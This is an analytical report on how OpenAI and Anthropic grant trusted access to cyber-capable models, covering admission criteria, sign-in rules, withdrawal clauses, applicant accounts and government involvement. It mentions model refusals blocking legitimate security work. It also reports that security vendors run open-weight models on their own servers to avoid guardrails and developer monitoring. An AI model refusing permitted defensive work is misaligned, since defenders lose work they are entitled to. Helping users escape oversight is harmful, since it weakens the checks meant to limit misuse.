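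The ban is still broader than it needs to be, because some of a vendor's customers could pass the checks Anthropic applies to its own customers. Anthropic already lets people who use Claude through certain outside platforms apply for Defense Access or Red Team Access on those platforms. A security vendor could similarly offer a promptable product only to customers Anthropic has verified.

OpenAI needs some ban on resale, since otherwise one approved firm could sell access to anonymous strangers. But OpenAI also bars Daybreak users from embedding the models in products for outside customers, even though a product that returns only patches is very different from a resold login. Vendors that want to build such a product must join a partner program. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, they submit a form, and OpenAI contacts them if their workflows are "a good fit". Partners can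 then build products with limited outputs, or run managed services in which trained staff operate the model. Those limits track risk well. But "a good fit" might mean safe or likely to sell, and a startup can't tell which. OpenAI also invites partners to "create differentiated offerings", meaning products that their competitors don't have.

OpenAI's addendum for trusted access removes the usual limits on a customer's liability, which could matter more to a small firm than any of these conditions. This gives customers a strong reason to be careful, but an honest two-person firm might decide that it can't take the risk, while a reckless one with no assets has little to lose. Liability capped at a fixed sum and backed by insurance would exclude fewer careful firms and give OpenAI a better chance of collecting damages.

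### Does it help to be a customer?

In June OpenAI wrote that a commercial agreement or purchase "alone does not guarantee access" to GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI could still favour existing customers under this policy, and in some of the surrounding advice it assumes that applicants already have a relationship with it. For example, it advises organisations that also run customer-facing products on its models to work with their "OpenAI contact" before applying.

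Most of the published names are large enterprises. In April OpenAI listed 17 organisations that had signed up to its program. Eight were banks or investment companies, including Goldman Sachs, Citi and BlackRock, and none was a hospital or a water or power company. The Stack's *Cybersecurity AI now lives in gated communities* reported that Oracle was the only sizeable general cloud provider on the list, and that it has "a rather special relationship" with OpenAI. Cisco and CrowdStrike, both Glasswing launch partners, were on the April list and appeared again in August among the new partners reported in Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

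Most of this has an innocent explanation. Big banks are critical, closely regulated and able to employ large security teams, so *Asymmetry by Design* would rate them highly on both scales. Many hospitals would score poorly on maturity. The April list also included two specialist security firms, iVerify and SpecterOps, which are far smaller than Citi. OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits to a grant program whose first recipients included Trail of Bits and Semgrep, so it was willing to fund some defenders' use of its models.

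The names alone can't show whether the criteria track risk or commercial standing. It would be more informative if OpenAI published how often it rejected applicants with and without an existing contract. If the two groups had similar security, a large difference in rejection rates would be hard to explain by risk. Even a company that passes a vendor's admission process may not be ready to use cyber AI, as Kale (2026) warns in *The waitlist is not the control*.

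Members can gain commercially from access, regardless of why they were admitted. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, gives the example of Google, which could use Mythos Preview to secure its browser while its competitors could not. The competitors' products might then be easier to attack once similar models became public. She also argues that a joint decision to exclude other firms could break US antitrust law. She proposes that the members ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a planned collaboration. The department could consider how long the exclusivity lasts and whether partners use the model only for security. It issued such letters quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

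Even admission to Anthropic's broader verification program has some marketing value. Cycode, a security vendor, announced its acceptance and said that verified access was "exactly what our platform needs to stay ahead". Cymulate tells customers in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that they benefit through its platform, without direct access to Anthropic's research environment.

### Complaints from outside

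Smaller vendors' main problem is the head start given to firms with access. In April, Runtime's *Cybersecurity AI now lives in gated communities* described Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs as a "caste system" that would entrench the largest cloud and security firms unless the two companies made a real effort to include startups. An architect at the security company Veracode, quoted by IT Brief UK, complained that most organisations couldn't use Mythos Preview, which also made Anthropic's results hard to check. Jacob Warner of Xcape said in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) that hoarding findings among elite technology firms had created "an untenable security imbalance". Willison supported the restriction but still called it bad news for "those of us who are not trusted partners".

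When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, Zemlin (2026) wrote in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that open-source maintainers would get free access, and that the best security tools must not end up only with "the few with the cash and the headcount". Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, which was a launch partner. Free access matters because Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens (small chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens. A project that used 200 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would owe $6,250, which is a lot for a volunteer.

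Stenberg had more trouble getting access. The Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega project offered it to him as curl's lead developer. He signed the contract and waited weeks, but never received it. Eventually someone who had access offered to scan curl and send him a report, and he happily accepted, since he had little time to experiment with prompts anyway. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity, and that the report had also identified a number of ordinary bugs. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes, and Stenberg concluded that the excitement over Mythos was "primarily marketing". But curl is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, so his result is weak evidence about neglected software.

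His case suggests that some maintainers don't need direct access, as long as somebody sends them good findings. Anthropic has sent such findings on a large scale. Its *Glasswing initial update* reported that Mythos Preview had flagged an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were serious.

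Every finding also makes work for a maintainer. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on them, and wanted companies that use curl to pay for more developers. The money Anthropic announced in April included up to $100 million in model usage credits, which don't pay salaries, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In August it added $35 million in credits for organisations that help patch open-source software. OpenAI took a more hands-on approach with Patch the Planet, which it founded with Trail of Bits to help projects fix the flaws that are found. More than 30 projects, including curl, had joined by June, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*.

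Both companies have opened their lowest tiers to individuals, and Anthropic offers small testing firms a route to Red Team Access. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reported that the company also committed up to $15 million to help US state, local, tribal and territorial governments. It is unclear how much of this was a response to complaints, since Anthropic had talked of wider access from the start.

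Small security vendors have gained less than maintainers. A maintainer can use a list of flaws, but a penetration tester has to direct the model through an attack, and a startup may want to build a product around the model. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reported in September that refusals were pushing vendors to combine several models and to run open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download, on their own servers, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can monitor what happens.

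## Stability: how criteria and permissions change

A penetration-testing firm that gets access to a cyber model may sign a year of client contracts that depend on it, so it needs some idea whether the access will last. Developers can change the terms of access in several ways. Anthropic, for example, could raise the minimum age for small testing firms from one year to two, which would affect only new applicants. It could require firms it has already admitted to replace their sign-in systems. Or it could revoke one firm's access without affecting the others.

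A new rule for applicants mostly hurts people who have been preparing under the old one, such as a founder who has waited eleven months for her firm to reach the required age of one year. New duties for members cost money and can interrupt work in progress. Withdrawing access can suddenly end a member's work, and others may not notice because it happens to one member at a time.

### Why the rules can't stay fixed

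OpenAI started its February pilot when its frontier models were at the level of GPT-5.3-Codex. By August it was delaying a later model, Astra, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the company expanded its cyber program days later. Rules written for the February model would probably have been too loose for Astra, while applying Astra's stricter requirements in February would have kept many defenders from using a much less dangerous model.

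The release of a powerful new model is a better reason to set stricter rules for that model than to change the rules for older ones, which are no more capable than before. The older models' rules may still need to change if one account unlocks both models, because a thief then has more to gain from stealing it, or if attackers have found a way past the old checks. But a developer can often attach new conditions to new models and leave existing arrangements alone.

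When members' duties have to change, notice gives them time to prepare, and a transition period lets them keep working while they adapt. Explaining the reason for a change helps them predict the next one. A member who knows that a sign-in rule is meant to stop phishing can guess that the developer will eventually reject weaker sign-in methods, and can buy equipment accordingly.

Giving notice leaves the weaker rule in force until the deadline. Suppose again that each member has a 1% chance per year of letting somebody steal its access. With 500 members, about one theft would happen during a ten-week notice period. If the new rule would have prevented half of such thefts, the delay would allow about half a theft on average. That risk seems worth accepting to avoid cutting off hundreds of defenders, unless attackers are already going after members' accounts.

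### OpenAI from the pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI's pilot offered individuals an automated identity check and gave a limited set of organisations more permissive models. On 14 April OpenAI added tiers for users willing to do more to prove they were defenders, and reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tier. It launched Daybreak in May and added the Blue and Red tiers on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

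These steps mostly added options beyond members' existing access, and those options required further approval. In August OpenAI said that some organisations' existing access might continue during the migration and told them to check their onboarding confirmation for the exact limits. Organisations that already had GPT-5.5-Cyber kept it, but new members couldn't get it. OpenAI will remove that model from its API on 1 February 2027. It had published the date by November, which gave users at least two months to move.

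Blue members' access has also become less useful, although OpenAI hasn't revoked any of it. The Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on OpenAI's newest models (Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and the two GPT-6.2 models), where members get the same safeguards as the public. Defenders who want fewer refusals therefore have to use an older model. OpenAI says it is working on extending Blue to Astra.

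The biggest change to members' duties was to how they sign in. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* set out the first version of the new requirement, which applied from 1 June to individuals using the most permissive models. They needed a security key or a passkey (a cryptographic credential that replaces a password), and software passkeys were acceptable. Organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on resisted phishing.

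OpenAI soon tightened this by requiring individual members to use a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September. Such a passkey stays on a physical device, so it is much harder to steal. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the change on 12 July, just over seven weeks ahead. Some members may have had less warning. Liu quoted an email calling the key an "important new security requirement" in *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model*. His post mentions Daybreak Blue, so if the email was his first notice of the rule, he had about three weeks' warning at most.

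Yubico (2026), which makes security keys, announced on 1 September that the requirement had taken effect. The same day, it began selling the pair of keys it offers with OpenAI in ten more countries, including Egypt and Malaysia. Members could use other compatible keys, but anyone in those countries who had waited for that pair had already missed the deadline. OpenAI's later help pages give existing individual members until 1 October, so those members apparently got an extra month.

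Members who didn't comply could still use ChatGPT, but their accounts returned to the standard level of access, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* had said they would. Registering a key afterwards doesn't restore the old access, because OpenAI requires people who lose it this way to verify their identity again and go through a new review, with no guarantee of approval. The identity check makes sense, because someone else might have taken over a poorly protected account. It is harder to see why registering a key late should lead OpenAI to review again whether the member is a suitable defender.

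Some members may have been unable to comply, because OpenAI doesn't offer Advanced Account Security on enterprise-managed accounts. Being in a Business workspace doesn't exempt an individual member from the requirement. Anyone who gets a reminder but can't enrol has to contact Support.

FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* reported that OpenAI was also tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. Members can look up whether their security key qualifies, but they can't check whether the tighter restrictions apply to their country because there is no published list of regions.

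### Anthropic from one level to three tiers

From April to October, Anthropic ran Project Glasswing alongside the original Cyber Verification Program, which had a single level of access and reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. The early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose data Anthropic doesn't keep (zero data retention). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes how the US government could also interrupt access, but Anthropic made the later changes to tiers and sign-in itself.

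On 6 October Anthropic combined the programs, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Members of either program didn't have to apply again and could keep using their current models under their existing terms, including the security requirements. Anthropic promised to move them into a suitable new tier for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. It also relaxed the rule on data so that organisations with a retention exemption could take part.

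Tying the new duties to new models was considerate, since nobody had to rebuild their systems just to keep what they had. But two firms doing the same work may have different duties because one joined earlier, and weaker controls remain for as long as the old models do. Large Glasswing partners also faced some uncertainty. By December, Specialized Access, the tier they were moving into, allowed up to 25 users, and Anthropic's help page doesn't cover whether that limit applied to a partner with, for example, 60 people using Mythos.

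Anthropic announced the next change along with the tiers. Organisations with Defense Access had until 15 December, ten weeks from 6 October, to adopt phishing-resistant sign-in and stop using API keys. Anthropic recommended moving to Workload Identity Federation, in which a customer's own systems confirm the identity of its software and the software receives short-lived credentials. The looser sign-in and key rules applied until the deadline, which limited the risk of waiting.

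The December text isn't entirely clear about the new rule. In one place Anthropic writes that it will no longer allow "static or long-lived API keys", and in another that it won't allow API keys at all. A small firm planning to use one-day keys would need to know which version applies.

Anthropic made other changes without announcing them on the help page. The December version still carries an update notice dated 6 October, although Anthropic had rewritten much of the page since then. It had started accepting applications for some customer products, and had replaced its single target of seven business days for decisions with separate targets for the two lower tiers and none for Specialized Access. It had also removed the passage that let existing members keep their old terms. Some of these edits helped applicants, but a member who wanted to remind Anthropic of the promise about old terms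 would need to have saved a copy of the page. A dated list of changes would have avoided this problem with very little effort.

### The power to withdraw access

Anthropic also rewrote its withdrawal clause. In October the clause was "We may review, narrow, or withdraw a grant." By December the clause let Anthropic take these steps at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it saw activity that broke its policies.

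The added condition gives members some protection. If a security company with access launches a product that competes with one of Anthropic's but has broken no policy, Anthropic can't use this clause to remove the company. Because the condition concerns a member's conduct, a member that behaves well also has some reason to expect to keep its access.

But the clause leaves much open. Anthropic writes the policies and decides whether a member has violated them. A trivial violation is enough, and the clause doesn't specify whether a whole organisation can lose access because of one careless employee. Anthropic may narrow access instead of withdrawing it, but it doesn't promise to do so first, to warn the member or to give a reason. It also doesn't say that it will withdraw access *only* for violations, so the terms members accept when they apply might allow other grounds.

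The condition could also be too narrow for safety. If a company in a country whose government can force companies to share technology bought a testing firm, the risk would rise even though the firm had done nothing wrong. The December wording no longer covers that case, as the October wording did. OpenAI deals with it more directly in the addendum that organisations accept when they apply, which requires them to report material changes to the information on their application form and makes failure to do so a breach.

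OpenAI's power to act is broader than Anthropic's. The addendum lets OpenAI take any steps that it alone judges necessary to protect its services "or its business".

| | Anthropic, October | Anthropic, December | OpenAI's addendum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for acting | None stated | Activity that violates Anthropic's policies | OpenAI's view of what its services or business need |
| Possible actions | Review, narrow or withdraw access | The same | Any, including suspension without a refund and new conditions |
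| Notice or reasons promised in the clause | None | None | None |

OpenAI doesn't need to find a violation to remove a member. The phrase "its business" might cover only threats to the company's security, such as a member whose systems criminals have taken over, or it might also cover a member whose success reduces OpenAI's sales. The same clause lets OpenAI demand extra documents from a single member or impose extra limits on it, so one member's duties can change as well as its permissions.

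Both companies need to be able to act quickly, since a stolen account can do damage within minutes and nobody can list every emergency in advance. They also have some much more precise rules, which let members see a removal coming and know what to fix. If an organisation with Red Team Access exceeds its user limit, Anthropic cuts off all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. When an individual loses Daybreak because of a security setting or subscription plan, OpenAI's notice identifies the requirement that changed.

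### A rule for everyone and a removal without reasons

In August several individual members of OpenAI's program lost access without warning. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on the company's forum, they say that around 19 August they found on the program's website that they had to start verification as if OpenAI had never approved them. One had got access only the day before. Another exchanged more than 20 messages with Support without learning their status or why it had changed.

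OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected a limited set of users, who would have to verify again. Several tried, and OpenAI's system found them ineligible. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a member who had used the program for more than a month reported that Support could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

The members reported this themselves, but OpenAI confirms the main point. It says it fixed a problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, and it apologises for the error. This suggests that the original approvals were faulty and that some of these people may never have met the criteria. If so, it was reasonable to check them again. Emailing them before removing their access would still have been fairer, since nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that they had misused it.

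Anthropic's December deadline may well inconvenience more people than OpenAI's error did, but affected firms could have known since October what they stood to lose and how to prevent it. They could warn their clients of a delay or hire somebody to change their systems, and if the rule was unreasonable, many other firms would have the same complaint. The member whom Support didn't help could do none of this. They couldn't tell whether OpenAI had made a mistake or suspected them of a crime, and other members couldn't learn from the case what to avoid.

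A developer that suspects a user of carrying out attacks should suspend access immediately, because the user could keep attacking throughout a ten-week notice period. It should then give a short explanation and have the decision reviewed by someone who didn't make it. The explanation needn't reveal how the developer detected the problem. If it only identified the day of the suspicious activity, a criminal would learn very little, but a penetration tester could send in the client's written permission for the test.

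## Consistency: are similar applicants treated alike?

A program is consistent if it gives the same result to applicants who are alike under its published criteria. No two applicants are alike in every way, so the criteria have to specify which differences count. Suppose two small testing firms both have everything on Anthropic's list for Red Team Access, but only one has a famous founder. Fame isn't on the list, so it would be a poor reason to admit only that firm.

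Consistency can only be judged within one program. OpenAI can refuse somebody Anthropic has accepted without either company being inconsistent, because each has its own criteria. Consistency also applies to the process as well as the final decision, since two similar applicants can get the same answer after very different waits.

### Why similar applicants get different results

Applicants are often less similar than they look. OpenAI warns organisations that "inaccurate or incomplete information" may delay their application or stop them from joining, so one of two equally skilled firms could fail because it left a section blank. Their applications would differ, even if the blank section reveals little about the firms.

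A technical error can also lead to different decisions for applicants who should have received the same one. The identity check might misread a passport, or the developer's system might record a successful check as "failed".

Even when the process works as intended, reviewers have to use their judgement. One might accept a client reference that another finds too vague, and the same reviewer might be stricter on a busy day. OpenAI's plan to automate its decisions would remove disagreement between reviewers, but a faulty automated check could reject a whole class of honest applicants.

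Favouritism means deciding on grounds outside the criteria, such as a large contract or a friendship. Honest disagreements between reviewers should help and hurt big customers about equally often, while favouritism keeps helping the same group. It isn't always easy to tell the two apart, because reviewers who find well-known names reassuring may favour large firms without meaning to.

An applicant who gets an unexplained refusal can't tell whether the cause was a missing document, a bug or favouritism. The applicant can supply a missing document, but an engineer has to fix a bug, and somebody from outside probably has to look at the files to deal with favouritism.

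### Accounts from Anthropic's applicants

In May, the newsletter AppSec Santa's author asked Claude to explain how a worm stole login tokens from developers' computers, and Claude refused. The author then applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program as a one-person research practice, citing published analyses of the worm. Anthropic promised an answer within two business days and approved the application after 3 hours and 27 minutes. Claude then answered the same question.

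*Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (Van de Meer, 2026) describes a similar process in September. Van de Meer, a German blogger who looks for security flaws and reports them to the systems' owners, showed official photo identification, filled in a form about his work and listed evidence that anyone could check, including his blog and public profiles. Anthropic's safeguards team then reviewed the application, and he got access.

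AppSec Santa guessed that Anthropic was looking for "public, demonstrable work tied to a specific organization". Both applicants had such work, as did the few security companies that had announced their acceptance by then. But because all of them were accepted, we can't tell whether public work makes the difference without also hearing from people who had plenty of it and were refused.

Approved applicants can't explain the decision much better than anyone else. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to the company Fintable, lists what Claude will no longer block and what it still will. It attributes the decision to "reviewing the details of your submission" but doesn't specify which details mattered.

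### Waiting and trying again

Waiting hurts applicants because the safeguards on Anthropic's public models "block most cyber work", according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The company has target times for its two lower tiers, though high demand is delaying Red Team reviews. It doesn't publish actual waiting times, so outsiders can't tell whether some firms wait much longer than others with similar evidence, or whether reviewers take applications in order.

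Giving applicants lower-tier access while their applications are pending reduces the harm from unequal waiting times, but a penetration tester with only Defense Access still can't do the main part of the job.

Anthropic recommends reapplying after the seven-day wait if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. Applicants can't edit or cancel an application after sending it, so someone who applies from the wrong account may have to wait for a decision and then another week before reapplying.

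Reapplying could also provide some of the best evidence of inconsistency. If a firm sent the same application twice within two weeks and Anthropic approved only the second, differences between applicants couldn't explain the change. Anthropic lets applicants download their application as a PDF, so the firm could prove the two versions were identical. It still wouldn't know whether a reviewer had changed their mind or somebody had fixed a bug.

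Anthropic's help page describes no way to appeal a rejected application. But people already in the program can report a mistakenly blocked request through a form in their approval email, and a team at Anthropic reviews these reports.

OpenAI's help pages set no target for decisions. For individuals, the rules on retrying have been confusing. Support staff have told applicants on the company's forum that verification "does not support retries or appeals", but the current help page allows another attempt if the verification page offers one. In August, members who had to verify again after a technical error by OpenAI reported that the system blocked them altogether after three failures.

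### Accounts from OpenAI's applicants

A security researcher at a Forbes Top 100 company was among those who got the reply about retries. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the researcher writes that Anthropic had verified them instantly. They then applied to OpenAI as an individual, for research unconnected with their job. They report that Persona, the company OpenAI uses to check identity, verified them each time, but OpenAI's page said that their identity couldn't be verified or that their account was ineligible, and told them to retry. They retried four or five times and always got the same message.

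Anthropic's acceptance of the researcher suggests that they are a genuine defender, but OpenAI may check for things Anthropic doesn't. A closer comparison is a colleague on the same team who, according to the researcher, applied to OpenAI and got in after a few tries on different devices. If changing devices made the difference, the cause was almost certainly technical, because nothing in OpenAI's criteria suggests that a defender's eligibility should depend on their device. The researcher suspected another cause, because they had first applied by accident through the form for organisations. OpenAI confirmed neither explanation on the forum.

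In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, another applicant reports saving a full record of the traffic between their browser and OpenAI. Before the identity check, OpenAI's system listed the account and subscription plan as eligible. Afterwards, it still listed both as eligible but marked the verification as failed.

The applicant acknowledged that Persona's message, "You've completed the form", didn't mean it had approved them. Some of the other people who report passing Persona's check may have seen only this message. The applicant asked OpenAI to compare Persona's final result with the one in its own records, and offered to drop the matter if the two matched. That comparison would have distinguished a recording error from a decision without revealing anything about fraud detection. But Support kept replying that it couldn't override or explain the result.

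The same thread includes someone whom OpenAI approved in April and later failed on a second account. They had opened that account at Support's suggestion, because their work email address couldn't use the security settings OpenAI was about to require. Their identity and presumably their skills hadn't changed. OpenAI might reasonably be suspicious because the new account was a day old, but it doesn't list account age among its requirements.

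A published criterion may sometimes explain the result. When people complained in *Trusted Access cyber verification error*, a member of staff asked which plan they were on, and several had free accounts, which aren't eligible. But two of them had stopped paying because verification had failed, and others with the same problem had paid plans. One applicant failed before Persona had opened a case, so nobody had looked at their passport. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a former member writes that OpenAI removed them in July only because they no longer had a paid plan. They bought one and applied again, but the page told them to retry.

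All these people chose to post, so we can't estimate a failure rate from their posts. If 5,000 individuals applied and a bug wrongly rejected 1% of them, that would be 50 people, easily enough to fill these threads. If the bug had rejected 20%, the threads might not look very different, since most people don't write about their problems on a company forum.

The accounts also don't show that Anthropic is more consistent than OpenAI. The Anthropic accounts come mainly from people who got access and wrote about it, while the OpenAI accounts come from a forum where people report problems. The forum threads do show that some applicants couldn't find out whether their problem was caused by a bug or a decision.

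### Which figures are public

Both companies publish some numbers about the people they admit, but neither appears to have published any about the people it turns away.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing at first, then about 150 more; no count for the Cyber Verification Program | Thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September |
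| Applications received | Not public | Not public |
| Approval rate | Not public | Not public |
| Reasons for refusal, with numbers | Not public | Not public |
| Time to a decision | Targets for two tiers and for client services; actual times not public | Not public |
| Appeals | None described; applicants can reapply after seven days | Staff say none for individual verification; no figures on repeat attempts |

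The Glasswing figures are from CyberScoop, and OpenAI's are from its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The figures show how fast the programs grew but not how selective they are. OpenAI's 2,000 approvals could be 80% of 2,500 applications or 10% of 20,000.

Even a full set of approval rates could mislead, because a company that advertises widely will attract more unsuitable applicants and refuse more of them, however fair it is. Rates for each tier and type of applicant would be more useful, especially with the most common reasons for refusal.

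### A test with matched applications

Researchers who study discrimination in hiring sometimes send employers pairs of made-up CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and count the replies. To study access decisions in a similar way, a researcher could recruit real firms that were already planning to apply, because made-up applicants would need forged passports and certificates.

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether Anthropic favours its existing customers when it grants Red Team Access. They find 100 small testing firms that already spend a lot on Claude and 100 that have never used it. Before anyone applies, an independent checker reviews each firm's documents and pairs every customer with a newcomer that has equivalent evidence. For example, both firms in a pair might have two certified testers, a registration about 14 months old and a recent client report. Both firms in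 each pair apply in the same week because Anthropic often changes its rules and models. Anthropic learns of the test only after it has made its decisions.

Say that Anthropic approves 80 of the 100 customers and 60 of the 100 newcomers. The gap is 20 percentage points, but some of it could be luck. The usual 95% margin of error for a gap between two groups is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.12

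or about 12 points. The true gap is therefore plausibly somewhere between 8 and 32 points, and luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

With only 20 firms in each group, the same rates would mean 16 approvals against 12. The gap is still 20 points, but the margin of error grows to about 28 points. The true gap could then be anything from 48 points in favour of customers to 8 points in favour of newcomers, so a test of that size can't show whether either group is favoured. Smaller gaps take far more firms to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 80% and 70%, the researcher would need about 290 firms in each group.

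Comparing the firms within each pair can make the result more precise. Suppose both firms gained access in 55 pairs, neither did in 15, only the customer did in 25, and only the newcomer did in 5. The totals are still 80 and 60, but the margin of error falls to about 10 points because differences between strong and weak pairs no longer count as noise.

### Why the matching matters

Without matching, a perfectly consistent program can produce the same 20-point gap. In this example, Anthropic approves 90% of firms with complete documents and 40% of the rest, whether or not they are customers.

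| | Existing customers approved | Newcomers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete documents | 72 of 80 | 36 of 40 |
| Incomplete documents | 8 of 20 | 24 of 60 |
| All firms | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The whole gap comes from customers being more likely to have complete documents, perhaps because an account manager helped them. That help might itself be a problem, but it doesn't mean reviewers treated equal applications unequally.

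A researcher can also match applicants on too many characteristics. Comparing only firms that spent the same amount on Claude, for example, would make it impossible to test whether spending affects access decisions. The published criteria are the right basis for matching because the developer has said it will use them to decide.

Even a well-matched test would not show the cause of any difference in treatment. Because newcomers have new accounts, an automated check that wrongly rejects new accounts would produce the same result as favouritism. The developer could distinguish between the causes much more easily than an outsider. To measure differences in judgement, it could give a second reviewer 100 old applications without the first reviewer's decisions and see how often the two disagree. It could then hide applicants' names and contracts from another reviewer. If large customers did noticeably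 worse, their status had probably been helping them. To find technical errors, it could compare its stored results with Persona's, as the applicant on the forum had asked. An outside auditor could do all of this under a confidentiality agreement.

Anthropic's highest tier may have too few applicants for any statistical test. There may be only a few dozen, and they may be very different organisations, so an auditor would have to read the individual files and judge whether the reasons recorded in them were consistent with each other.

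### When the criteria are vague

A matched test needs criteria precise enough to match applicants on. Anthropic's minimum of two certified testers is easy to match on. But one of OpenAI's criteria for organisations is their ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem, and no checker could confirm that two firms are equally able to do that.

Suppose two firms have equivalent staff, certificates, clients and security controls, and OpenAI admits only one. The rejected firm complains, and OpenAI replies that the other firm would do more for the ecosystem. This might be true, or someone might have thought of it after the decision. No fact about the two firms could prove the reply wrong, and OpenAI could have given the same reply if it had chosen the other firm.

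Anthropic's warning that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval also makes inconsistency hard to prove. If a firm with two certified testers is refused without a reason, it can't show that it was treated inconsistently, because Anthropic may have had some other ground. If Anthropic gave too few testers as the reason, the firm could use the published minimum to show that the decision was a mistake.

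A large gap between well-matched groups would still be awkward for OpenAI, which would have to argue that its existing customers happened to be better for the ecosystem than newcomers with the same qualifications. But nobody outside the company would have the evidence to refute that argument.

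## When the government helps choose who gets access

Since June 2026, US officials have helped choose who gets some of the most capable models first. An applicant who is refused one of these models without explanation therefore can't be sure whom to complain to, as they could if OpenAI or Anthropic had made the decision alone.

### The order's terms for trusted partners

The voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June would let developers ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model" and give officials access to it for up to 30 days, according to the text in the Federal Register. Developers could also "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners", who would get the model after the officials but before the public. The order doesn't limit how long partners could have the model before its public release.

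The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered, based on classified tests of its hacking abilities and after consulting other officials. A security firm therefore can't tell in advance whether the next model it wants will be covered.

The order is vaguer about partners than about models. It doesn't say which official chooses them or who prevails if a developer wants a partner whom the government rejects. It also doesn't define "trusted partners". The closest it comes to a criterion is the purpose of early access, which is "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". The infrastructure goal would favour a power company over a video game company, but "secure innovation" could fit almost any technology company. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives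 critical infrastructure companies as an example of trusted partners, but that is the service's own interpretation.

A separate part of the order directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help small operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Many of these operators would bring a developer little revenue, so officials who took this task seriously could correct a commercial bias in who gets access. But the order does not make these operators trusted partners.

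The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of new models, and it gives nobody a right to sue the government for ignoring its terms. Executive orders normally include this limit on lawsuits, which leaves rights under other laws intact. A firm left off the partner list would therefore need another law to sue under, and it could still lose, as Custodia Bank did when it relied on a statute to challenge the Federal Reserve's refusal to give it an account.

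### GPT-5.6 and its twenty partners

Formally, a developer can stay out of the scheme and choose its own partners. But in mid-June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic took both offline to comply, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

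While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to what its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* calls a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Quartz (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that there would be 20 partners.

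The framework didn't exist yet, so no official had designated GPT-5.6 a covered model under it. The preview also held back the whole GPT-5.6 series, including both the flagship, Sol, and Luna, a fast and cheap model.

If OpenAI only shared its partners' names with the government, OpenAI alone decided who got access, but if officials had to approve each one, every partner had to satisfy both OpenAI and the government, and neither had published its criteria. The second seems closer to what happened. In a memo to employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The Decoder added that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had called Altman even after OpenAI had shared its plans with senior officials. O'Brien also reported that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. Inventing an approval process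 would have been risky because officials could deny it, though Altman may have wanted his staff to blame the government for an unpopular delay.

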